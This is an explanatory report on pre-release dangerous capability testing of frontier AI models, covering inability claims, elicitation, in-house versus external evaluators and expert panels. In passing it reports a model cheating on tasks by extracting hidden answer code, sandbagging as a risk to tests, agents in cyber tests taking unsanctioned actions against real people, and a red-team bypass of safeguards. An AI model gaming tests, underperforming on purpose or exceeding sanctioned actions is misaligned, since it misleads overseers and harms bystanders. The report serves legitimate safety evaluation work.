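# Who tests AI models for dangerous capabilities before release: expertise, incentives and time

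## What an inability claim asks of its evaluators

Before an AI company releases a new model, it normally tests whether the model can do dangerous things such as finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems or guiding someone with little training through making a biological weapon. Researchers call these tests dangerous capability evaluations. If the model fails them, the company can make an inability claim, which argues that the model is safe to release, at least in that respect, because it cannot do the harm in question. The credibility of that claim depends on who ran the tests, how hard they tried and how long they had.

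An inability claim is about the model without its safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) words it as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". A model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, since a user can persuade it to comply or train the refusal away. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) uses a robber and a diamond to distinguish this argument from others. The diamond could be safe because the robber is in jail, or because this robber does not steal. The inability argument is that the robber is an infant, so the diamond is safe without a jail and whatever his character.

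In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) described inability as the main argument companies gave for the safety of their systems. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, expected it to lose that place as models crossed successive danger thresholds. Models have begun to cross them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic still makes an inability claim about the next level of capability. It holds, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

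### Drawing a capability out

Suppose a host believes that one of her guests cannot speak French. If the guest chats fluently with a waiter, the host is wrong, but if the guest speaks no French all evening, the host has learned very little. Perhaps nobody spoke to the guest in French, or she learned it at school and would recover it after a week in France. She might even prefer that people not know. A host who wanted to find out would seat her beside a French speaker, start with easy questions and allow more than one evening.

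Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to show the strongest performance it can reach on a task. Evaluators reword their instructions, give the model tools and let it try again after mistakes. They may also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. Much of the work goes into the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test.

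The harness can determine the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case from the company's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed the earlier part of a long run so that the model retained the important information. Evaluators who left that feature out would have recorded weaker performance. The computing budget also matters. In a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, and OpenAI advises evaluators to report such a score as a lower bound.

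Under-elicitation occurs when testing reports less capability than the model has because the evaluators did not draw it out. Even a careful, competent team would have under-elicited if it had stopped at 10 million tokens because that was all it could afford.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

Evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous capability by getting it to perform the task once. Showing that it lacks the capability is much harder, as Clymer and colleagues point out, because the model may have abilities that no one has yet found. A failed attempt shows only that a particular team did not get the model to perform the task with the means and time it had.

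A team's failure to find a capability is still evidence that the model lacks it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the team would miss a capability that was there. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a model can do some task. If the team would miss the capability with probability q, and would never report one that is absent, then the chance that the model has it after the team fails to find it is q/(1 + q). That chance is about 9 per cent for a strong team that misses one time in ten and about 41 per cent, hardly lower than before the test, for a hurried team that misses seven times in ten, though both teams could publish the same score.

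Evaluators also have to check that a success is real before they treat it as proof of a capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated around 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted the cheating as success, and it regarded neither number as robust. Evaluators can settle whether a success is real by reading the record of the run, but to interpret a failure they have to judge runs that nobody attempted.

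Set out in full, the inference from failed tests to safety looks like this:

1. To cause the harm with this model, a person would have to get it to perform certain tasks at a certain level.
2. The evaluators tried to get that performance, and the model stayed well short of it.
3. **No one likely to use or steal the model will get much more out of it than the evaluators did.**
4. The model that people use after release is, in the respects that matter, the model that the evaluators tested.
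5. Therefore no one likely to use or steal the model can cause the harm with it.

The third line is the effort premise. Test scores alone cannot establish it, because it compares the evaluators with other people.

In their cyber template, Goemans and colleagues give as an example of harm a model that lets a "technical non-expert" find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. Evaluators give the model capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver must retrieve a string hidden in a target system. They set the pass mark by estimating, ideally from experiments, how non-experts and apprentices would do on the same challenges with only internet search. A model score below the apprentice's supplies the second premise of the inability argument. The argument also needs a separate claim that there was no under-elicitation,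 which Goemans and colleagues say can happen because the evaluators did not work hard enough or because the model underperformed on purpose, known as sandbagging.

Writers state the effort premise differently. Balesni and colleagues require either that elicitation bring performance close to the model's ceiling or that evaluators know how to extrapolate to the ceiling from what they observed. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) likewise describes dangerous capability evaluations as relying on the assumption that the model performs as well as it can. Clymer and colleagues instead require a testing team "sufficiently competitive" with users at finding ways to cause harm. The comparative version is better for this purpose because elicitation techniques improve quickly, so no team can show that it has reached the ceiling, and because performance that no likely user could reach does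 no damage.

The comparison also shows how far below the dangerous level a model must score for an inability claim to hold. Let s be the score the evaluators reached, t the score at which the model becomes dangerous, and g the further gain that the most capable likely user would get. The claim holds if s + g is less than t. Evaluators measure s and choose t with the help of experts, but they can only estimate g. Clymer and colleagues call the distance between s and t a margin of safety, and it has to be larger than g. For a very weak model, the margin is so large that even a poor test is enough, but when s is close to t, the whole argument depends on the estimate of g.

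### Whose effort counts

Estimating g requires a threat model, which is an account of who might cause the harm, by what route and with what resources. In its elicitation guidelines of March 2024, METR gives three reasons why evaluators should look beyond the model as it stands. First, if someone steals the model, or the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), outsiders can fine-tune it. Second, even if the weights stay secure, a great many users will try different prompts and tools on a widely available model. Third, the developer might have adjusted the model so that it fails the particular test tasks but keeps most of the underlying ability.

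Under those guidelines, the evaluators finish by declaring that they do not think another team could significantly improve on their result. This is close to the effort premise but weaker, because another evaluation team might work under the same deadline. An outside evaluator may have had the model for days, while the people in the threat model may have months if the developer hosts the model, or as long as they like if they hold the weights. They can also use techniques invented after the test. When such a technique appears, the developer can withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall published weights.

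Attackers may also have better resources than evaluators. Goemans and colleagues mention that a state could fine-tune a model on a private database of software vulnerabilities, in which case the evaluators' own fine-tuning would be a poor guide to what the attacker could do. Evaluators also work under restraints that attackers can ignore. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), staff gave AI agents internet access during a cyber test to mirror an attacker's tools, and in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming most of its work. It had little choice, but the tighter controls make its test conditions a little less like those of an attack.

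Evaluators sometimes have an advantage over attackers, because developers may give them a version of the model that does not refuse requests and advice on how to get the best from it. An ordinary criminal has to get past the safeguards first. Goemans and colleagues accept that limited elicitation may be enough when the threat model includes only unsophisticated attackers. For sophisticated attackers, they want state-of-the-art elicitation and thresholds low enough to allow for capabilities the evaluators missed, although low thresholds will sometimes flag a harmless model.

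Later inability claims are harder to support than early ones. Once a model can help a novice, the remaining claim is that it can't help people with more skill and money. A group trying to develop a new biological weapon would probably put far more work into using the model than a novice copying a known one, and evaluators would have to match that effort to rule out such help.

### From checkpoint to publication

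A test by an outside group begins when the developer hands over a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training. If that checkpoint differs from the released version, the fourth premise needs separate justification. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR ran both through an API, which let it use the models without receiving their weights. OpenAI also supplied the model's raw chain of thought (its written intermediate reasoning), a set-up guide for its Codex harness and answers to a questionnaire on risk. The hand-over starts the access window, the period before release in which an evaluator can use the model.

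The evaluators then set up their tests by connecting the model to their tasks and harness, making trial runs and fixing what breaks. OpenAI now asks outside capability evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, because users are likely to use the same interface. Set-up takes up part of the access window, so evaluators have less than the full window for testing.

During testing, the evaluators run the tasks, read the records and try to work out why the model failed. When the set-up caused a failure, they fix the set-up and run the task again. METR has written a detailed procedure for this cycle. Evaluators also read the records of successful attempts in the same way, which is how METR caught the cheating.

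The evaluators then send their findings to the developer, ideally early enough to affect its release decision. Anthropic reports that input from external testers contributes to its risk judgments and launch decisions. A developer may also choose a limited release. The large increase in capabilities in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, led Anthropic to give access only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

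Publication usually comes last. The developer issues a system card, a document on the model's tests and risks, and the outside evaluator may publish its own report. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, though METR said it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### Who does the testing

Most of the work falls to a small number of organisations.

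- Developers' own teams do the largest share. Anthropic ran the majority of its tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house.
- METR concentrates on how well models carry out long tasks on their own. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, for which it accepted access and tokens from companies but no payment.
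- Apollo Research looks for deception and sandbagging. In its test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports, the model answered correctly even when it understood that high scores might block its deployment.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models can contribute to biological threats.
- Irregular, a security company, tests their ability to attack computer systems.
- UK AISI is a directorate of Britain's science and technology ministry. It has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out. The US government had asked American developers not to give it unreleased models, a request that it has since dropped, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).
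- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now has the name NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers. Its staff have recently had to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Commercial auditors may soon join them. Leading American developers have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

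## In-house and external evaluators

In-house evaluators have almost every practical advantage over external ones. They work beside the people who trained the model, can test it during training and can use the company's computing power. External evaluators usually get access late and through an API. But if a company relies only on its own tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the public has to trust the party that wants to release it. External evaluators also provide the first direct evidence on the effort premise, because they are the first people outside the company to find out how much they can get the model to do.

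### What in-house teams can do, and what they miss

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in-house, including some that outsiders would have struggled to run. Its staff gave the automated biological tests to several snapshots of the model from different points in training, and to a version without safeguards, and reported the highest score. This reduces the risk that one weak snapshot makes the model look safer than it is. Staff also used Opus 5 daily in their own research and engineering before release, which few outside evaluators could have done as extensively. That use was the most significant factor in Anthropic's judgement that the model could not replace its researchers.

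In-house teams can also fine-tune a model on a large scale. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model on harmful tasks to estimate how dangerous a malicious actor could make it in areas such as biology and cyber attack. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that such work needs infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". When a developer publishes a model's weights, much of g, the further gain that the most capable user would get, may come from fine-tuning, and the developer may be the only party able to estimate that gain before release.

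In-house teams tend to look hardest where they expect to find something, so they can miss problems elsewhere. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It warns that the pace and commercial pressure of AI development can leave well-meaning developers with blind spots.

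When Anthropic tested Opus 5 for biological capabilities, it held no red-teaming sessions with experts and ran no uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. It skipped both because it judged that Opus 5 was no more capable than an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. Yet Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic ranked Opus 5 lower because it had seen the model waste effort checking its own work and misjudge the scope of tasks.

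Anthropic's main example in its case for lighter testing was a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design campaign. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 of the designs requested. An early snapshot of Opus 5 had two attempts, and delivered 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other. Three runs are weak evidence for ranking two models, and a patient user might get around the snapshot's endless checking with a different instruction. Heavier testing might have explained the failures. Anthropic acknowledges that it had not run the experiment at scale, and says that getting the most scientific help from a model is "challenging and error-prone" even for experts.

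A developer's own products can also make a model perform worse in testing. Anthropic later had teams of experts attempt biological research tasks with Claude Mythos 5.2, and the teams reported significant operational problems. According to system card passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these problems came from particular products and tools, not necessarily from the model. A determined user with better tools would not have had the same problems.

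### What outsiders bring, and what they miss

External evaluators bring methods that the developer did not choose. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, made this point in an August 2025 report on third-party assessments. Its examples were METR's task suites for autonomous research and Apollo Research's techniques for detecting scheming. The Forum also considers outsiders particularly useful in highly specialised or classified fields, where a developer may lack the data and expertise. A government team with security clearances can test a model against information that the company's staff may not see.

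External evaluators tend to miss capabilities because they have fewer resources than in-house teams, including fewer hard tasks. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not establish one. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR would have needed more hard tasks to find the limit, so it also used background trends and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic, which suggested that the model was roughly in line with the trend.

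By September, information from Anthropic had become the main evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on material such as scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, supplemented by its own tests over ten business days of API access. Anthropic then reported that METR's findings from external testing were consistent with its own assessment. This agreement is some evidence for the assessment, since METR knows what to ask and could have objected, but it is weaker than agreement between two teams that had gathered their evidence separately, because an error in Anthropic's benchmark scores would have misled both.

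Readers also need to know what question an external evaluator was trying to answer. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks to look for evidence on whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It stated that the work was not meant to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. Anyone who cites such a test as outside confirmation that a model lacks a dangerous capability claims more than the evaluator did.

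Deeper access can narrow the gap in knowledge between in-house and external evaluators. METR's (2026) observations about Mythos 5.2 relied on API access and some company information. For a fuller picture, METR referred readers to its separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used far more internal material. This material helped METR judge the evidence better than before, but its readers could not do so because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

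### The outside testing of Claude Opus 5

For Opus 5, Anthropic gave UK AISI an earlier snapshot of the model and let the institute test its cyber abilities as it saw fit. The institute ran the model on three cyber ranges, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, in eight of ten attempts, which was comparable to Mythos 5. On "Doing Life", a similar network with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. It did not finish "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system. UK AISI concluded that the two models were similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once they had gained access.

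In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 scored well below Mythos 5. When staff gave the models known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 5 wrote a full working exploit in 131 of 250 trials and Mythos 5 did so in 221. On CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks that Irregular designed, Opus 5 solved 33.7 per cent of the challenges and Mythos 5 solved 47 per cent.

Both sets of results may be right. The Firefox test measures skill in exploiting software flaws, whereas UK AISI builds its ranges around common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. This can't fully explain the difference, because CyScenarioBench also tests multi-stage attacks. Differences in snapshots or token budgets may also have contributed. Still, the in-house scores alone would have suggested that Opus 5 was worse than Mythos 5 at attacking small companies, and UK AISI found little difference. The institute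 also had not measured the model's full ability. It noted that a higher token limit would probably improve performance, but warned that its ranges had no active defenders.

Three companies tested Opus 5's safeguards under contract. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours and completed one of the harmful tasks, using prompts specific to that task. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Gray Swan's automated attacker failed after 150 attempts at each task. These results are evidence of how hard the safeguards are to bypass, but they do not support an inability claim, which concerns the model with its safeguards removed. Any total of the "external testing" hours in a system card should therefore exclude the time spent on these tests.

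### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three uses of outside assessors. They differ a good deal in what they add to an inability claim.

In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's work. They may rerun its tests, examine whether the tests measure the right thing, or assess whether the results support the conclusion. OpenAI chose this approach for gpt-oss. Since few outsiders could have repeated its fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and test records with external assessors. It changed the fine-tuning process in response to some of their recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting others.

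External reviewers can also find a developer's safety argument inadequate. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

External evaluators who only confirm a developer's findings will often miss what the developer missed. If the developer used a poor harness, an evaluator who repeats the test exactly will get the same low score. Checking a test's design will not reveal mistakes in running it, and checking the developer's argument depends on what the developer wrote down. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies on Anthropic's internal report alone and calls itself relatively lightweight.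 It expects future reviews to have different terms, because Anthropic had since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

In a robustness assessment, an outside team tests the developer's conclusion using different methods, as UK AISI did with its cyber ranges. This is the most direct check on whether the developer tried hard enough to draw out the model's capabilities, because a second team has tried to do better. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outside teams' methods vary in quality and that the work takes substantial time.

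Supplementation means that outsiders provide skills or materials the developer lacks. For Opus 5, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished biological sequences, which the model could not have seen in training, and graded the model's designs. Dyno also had results from 57 skilled human participants for comparison. Such help improves the tasks and makes it easier to set t, the score at which the model becomes dangerous. But Anthropic decided how to run the model and for how long, so the tests still depended on in-house elicitation.

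The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, while one close to it might also need robustness assessments. This fits the safety margin, since further attempts to raise s, the score the evaluators reached, matter most when s is close to t. But the developer's own tests usually determine how close the model appears to be, so an under-elicited model may never get the closer examination. A developer could guard against this by letting at least one outside team choose its own methods for testing any model much stronger than its predecessor.

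### Passing on the developer's skill

Developers can reduce external evaluators' disadvantage by telling them how to get the best performance from a model. OpenAI reports in its May 2026 playbook that it gives these evaluators specific guidance on maximum elicitation. The company calls the baseline run through Codex a "common floor", so evaluators may use something stronger.

OpenAI also wants evaluators to choose a harness that suits the claim they are testing. To measure a model's maximum capability, they should use the best set-up and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. To compare models, they should keep the set-up fixed or choose a few standard harnesses in advance. METR uses a small set of reusable harnesses to run models through the same tasks when it measures time horizons. A standard harness may lack something that one model needs, so a low score in a comparison is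 weak evidence that the model is incapable of a task. For maximum elicitation, OpenAI would ideally have a harness built for each task and model, but it considers this impractical at present.

External evaluators have strong reasons to take the developer's advice. Without it, they may spend much of a short access period learning what the developer's staff already know, and a model's poor score may reflect only their inexperience with it. But the advice comes from the team whose mistakes they are supposed to catch, and it won't include techniques that team never thought of.

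Invented numbers show how these effects can work against each other. Suppose again that there is an even chance that the model has a capability, and that no team reports one it lacks. When the capability is present, the developer's team misses it three times in ten. An outside team working without advice misses it six times in ten, whether or not the developer found it. With advice, the outside team misses it only three times in ten overall, but its misses now overlap more with the developer's, so it fails to find eight in ten of the capabilities that the developer missed.

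| Testing | Chance that every test misses a capability the model has | Chance that the model has it after every test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 30% | 23% |
| Developer, then outsiders without advice | 18% | 15% |
| Developer, then outsiders with advice | 24% | 19% |
| Developer, then outsiders with advice, then outsiders' own methods | 14% | 13% |

The last row assumes that the outsiders' own methods still miss six in ten of whatever remains. In this example, advice halves the outsiders' error rate but makes it less reassuring when they find nothing. With less overlap, the advice would be worth having even on its own. Nobody has good figures for these quantities, but whatever they are, outsiders should run the developer's recommended set-up first, leave enough time to try other methods, and report the two sets of scores separately.

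Evaluators can use a developer's tool without being limited by it, as UK AISI showed when it tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5. Its experts used OpenAI's Codex to build their own harness, which carried a successful bypass from one turn of a conversation to the next. According to OpenAI, the technique produced forbidden cyber content for every malicious request the company had supplied.

### The costs of outside access

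External testing takes up the developer's staff time and creates some security risk. Anthropic has said that working with METR required significant science and engineering support. Staff have to keep an unreleased model running behind access controls, often while the company is changing its own systems, and answer questions when a test breaks. Repeating a large test also uses computing power that the developer could use elsewhere. This support helps evaluators find out what the model can do. If nobody answers their questions, they are more likely to record a broken set-up as a limit of the model.

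The security risks of giving evaluators access to a model range from theft of the model to careless handling of passwords. Hurel and colleagues mapped these risks with 39 experts, including staff of AI companies and evaluators, and rated each risk for each kind of access. They found some risk even when evaluators can only send the model questions, since someone could use the answers to train a copy. The ability to alter a model's internal workings carried the most risk, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. In one of their examples, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on a public file-sharing network.

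Google, which has an interest in how much access developers are expected to give, supported the project. The paper states that its views do not necessarily represent the company's, and it argues for secure access over blanket restrictions. Its ratings rest largely on expert judgement, and it acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical and that not all of its examples come from third-party evaluation. The paper is therefore a useful list of what could go wrong, but it gives little idea of how often evaluators have caused a leak.

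Most of the remedies come from ordinary computer security. Developers can keep the weights in a protected environment that prevents anyone from exporting them, require hardware security keys and make credentials expire automatically. Evaluators can screen and train their staff and set rules for storing transcripts. Contracts can require the evaluator to destroy data after the work and report any breach. For GPT-5, OpenAI also agreed, where necessary, to retain none of the external evaluators' data, which helps keep their test questions private.

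Tests can also cause harm. In a UK AISI cyber test that affected real people, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Evaluators who test a model without its safeguards need to contain it and protect it from theft.

Some of the proposed security controls would make under-elicitation more likely. Hurel and colleagues list limits on API access, connections restricted to a defined task and time-limited access for red teams. An evaluator under all three could not follow up an unexpected result, try a new harness or run the long attempts that cyber scores depend on. Automatic expiry of credentials and a ban on exporting weights interfere much less with testing, so a developer worried about security should start with those. If the developer also restricts the tests, the evaluators should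 list the restrictions beside their scores so that readers know which attempts they could not make.

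## Domain experts and machine-learning engineers on the team

An evaluation team that lacks the right skills can miss a capability even with plenty of access to the model. Domain experts, such as virologists or specialists in network intrusion, can recognise a dangerous answer, while machine-learning engineers know how to get a model's best answer. Few people can do both, so most teams need experts and engineers.

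### One biology test from start to finish

To test whether a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, a team first has to work out what stops such a person today. The model adds danger only if it helps with those obstacles. Virologists know where laboratory work goes wrong, but they may know little about how an attacker would buy materials or avoid the police. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a large Amazon trial that used separate technical and operational experts. A technical expert could qualify with a finished or nearly finished doctorate in the relevant field, specific expertise in such weapons or, for radiological and nuclear plans, decades of technical work at a reactor. The operational experts had studied terrorism or organised crime,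 or had long experience of them in military, intelligence or police work.

Some information about threats is classified, which gives government teams an advantage. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, advises against overstating this advantage. Much biological testing concerns ordinary abilities, such as helping to fix a failed experiment, and needs no security clearance.

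Domain experts write the tasks. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, some of which require knowledge that people normally gain by working in a lab. Evaluators learn more from open-ended questions than from multiple-choice ones, but someone has to define the right answer precisely enough for an AI model to grade the responses. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI's account of its first year, domain experts do this job. The institute then calibrates the AI grader against scores from human experts.

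Engineers build the harness, and biologists advise them on which tools a working scientist would use. When a run fails, both need to read the record. In its test of GPT-5.5, SecureBio found that the model's biological reasoning was strong, but that simple mistakes, such as bad indentation in a Python script, sometimes spoiled it. An engineer would see at once that such a mistake is weak evidence about the model's ability in biology.

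Other failures take a biologist to understand. GPT-5.5 often refused protein-design tasks and then offered an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original task. In one task, it stated a refusal in every run and still earned marks. An engineer who scored refusals as zeros would have missed this.

Gupta and colleagues had at least two technical and two operational experts score each plan without knowing whether a model had helped write it. They called in another expert when two scores were far apart, for instance by three or more points on an 11-point scale.

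The last step is to decide what the scores mean for risk, and for that a team has to know how far people would get without the model. In the Amazon trial, experts found instruction of at least expert quality in 19 to 69 per cent of the model-assisted plans, depending on whether the weapon was chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. But when Gupta and colleagues compared these plans with plans that people had made using the internet alone, they confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons.

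Cyber teams divide the work in a similar way, although grading is often easier. In a capture-the-flag challenge, software can check whether the model found the hidden string. Harder tests still need specialists. FrontierCyber, the benchmark in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws and no prepared route to the goal. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in these targets. Because there is no answer key, someone who understands the target has to confirm that such a finding is real.

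### Two opposite errors

Domain experts with little experience of AI models can mistake a refusal, or a poor answer to a bad prompt, for a lack of knowledge. Two of SecureBio's experts could not assess GPT-5.5's knowledge of their specialities because it refused so many of their questions. They recognised the problem, but a less experienced tester might have concluded that its knowledge of virology was limited.

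Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of SecureBio's questions on dangerous human pathogens, yet it outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers would give Opus 4 a very low score. Leaving them out could inflate a model's score, since the questions it answers may be the easier ones. The best remedy is to test a version of the model that does not refuse. Anthropic used one for the tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in which refusals were most likely to lower the score, though even this version occasionally refused or underperformed.

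A well-designed biology task can still understate a model's abilities if nobody considers the computing budget. In one of Anthropic's tests, people had two to three hours to design RNA sequences, while Mythos 5.1 was limited to two hours of tool use and one million tokens, worth about $50. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. It still agrees with Anthropic's claim that the model lacks dangerous capabilities related to new weapons.

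Engineers who do not know the subject are more likely to accept a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's red teamers probed Mythos 5.1 in open-ended sessions and found order-of-magnitude scaling errors, as well as yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while others carried them into plans that an engineer might well have passed when grading them.

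Lack of subject knowledge can also lower scores. One of Anthropic's tests covers evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Anthropic says the test's automatic scorer may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work in a laboratory. Rejecting valid approaches is the more serious error when a developer claims that a model lacks a capability, because it makes a capable model look safe. Anthropic intends to drop the test from future system cards.

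A team may also test the wrong step. In the Amazon trial, the model gave no detectable help with the science of chemical weapons, but the help it gave people in revising the operational side of existing plans approached the threshold for concern. A team made up only of chemists and engineers could easily have missed the operational help. UK AISI found a similar problem in cyber testing, where a model's performance varied so much between areas that a low score in one was weak evidence of its ability in the others.

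### Evidence on who gets more out of a model

No controlled trial appears to have given the same model and dangerous task to domain experts alone, engineers alone and mixed teams. The nearest substitute is an exercise that Anthropic ran with Frontier Design Group. It paired five PhD-level biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists.

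The specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage came from noticing technical details, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that was missing from the model's answers. Generalists working with a skilled model user seem to have made up most of the difference. But every team had such a user, so the exercise cannot show how much that person contributed, and five teams are too few to measure the specialists' advantage precisely.

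Other evidence suggests that skill with models matters a good deal. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. Yet the models alone often beat the novices using them, presumably because the novices asked poor questions or threw away good answers. An evaluator who looked only at the novices' scores would have underestimated the models.

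*RSP Evaluations*, an extract from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial of the model in which mean scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for the model working as an agent. Participants who had help from Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who had help from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Poor elicitation may also have affected the largest and longest randomised trial of novices doing complex biology in a physical laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), access to language models helped participants get further through laboratory protocols even where it did not raise the number who finished. Their confidence in the models' usefulness fell between the second and eighth weeks. The researchers suggest that participants may have struggled to get the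 most out of the models, so novices more skilled at using them might have achieved more. A lack of manual skill may also have limited the results, and the trial could not separate the two explanations.

Subject knowledge seems to help with elicitation too. Anthropic's science fellows, who joined its red teaming for the first time with Mythos 5.1, reported that they needed their expertise to phrase questions that drew out useful information. An older OpenAI trial of GPT-4 included 50 experts and 50 students. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by an average of 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Refusals may explain part of that difference, since the model refused requests in about a tenth of the students' chats.

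This evidence supports mixed teams, but a manager can't tell from it whether to hire a virologist or an engineer next. Researchers could find out by running a trial that randomly assigns people to work with or without a domain expert, and with or without an expert in using models. The Amazon trial shows that it is possible to recruit enough people. Its organisers also recorded participants' experience with language models, but they used this information to balance the groups.

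### How many experts are enough

Expert panels are often very small. According to the outside critique, Anthropic's judgement on weapons for Mythos 5.1 may have depended on fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry. Anthropic asked its panel to rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. With only three chemists, nobody can tell whether the third applied a stricter standard, chose a harder scenario or was worse at using the model.

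The number of experts matters because a capability may appear only when an expert approaches the model in the right way. If a fraction p of qualified experts would find it, and they work independently, a panel of n misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When one expert in five would find it, a panel of three misses it about 51 per cent of the time and a panel of ten about 11 per cent. Real panels do worse than this because experts who share a harness and instructions tend to miss the same things. Some developers pay bounties to outsiders to widen the search.

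*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that would help readers decide how much weight to give the verdict of such a panel. Developers would describe who graded the answers and how far the graders agreed. If an AI model did the grading, they would also state whether anyone had compared its grades with those of human graders.

### From the joint test of 2024 to the teams of 2026

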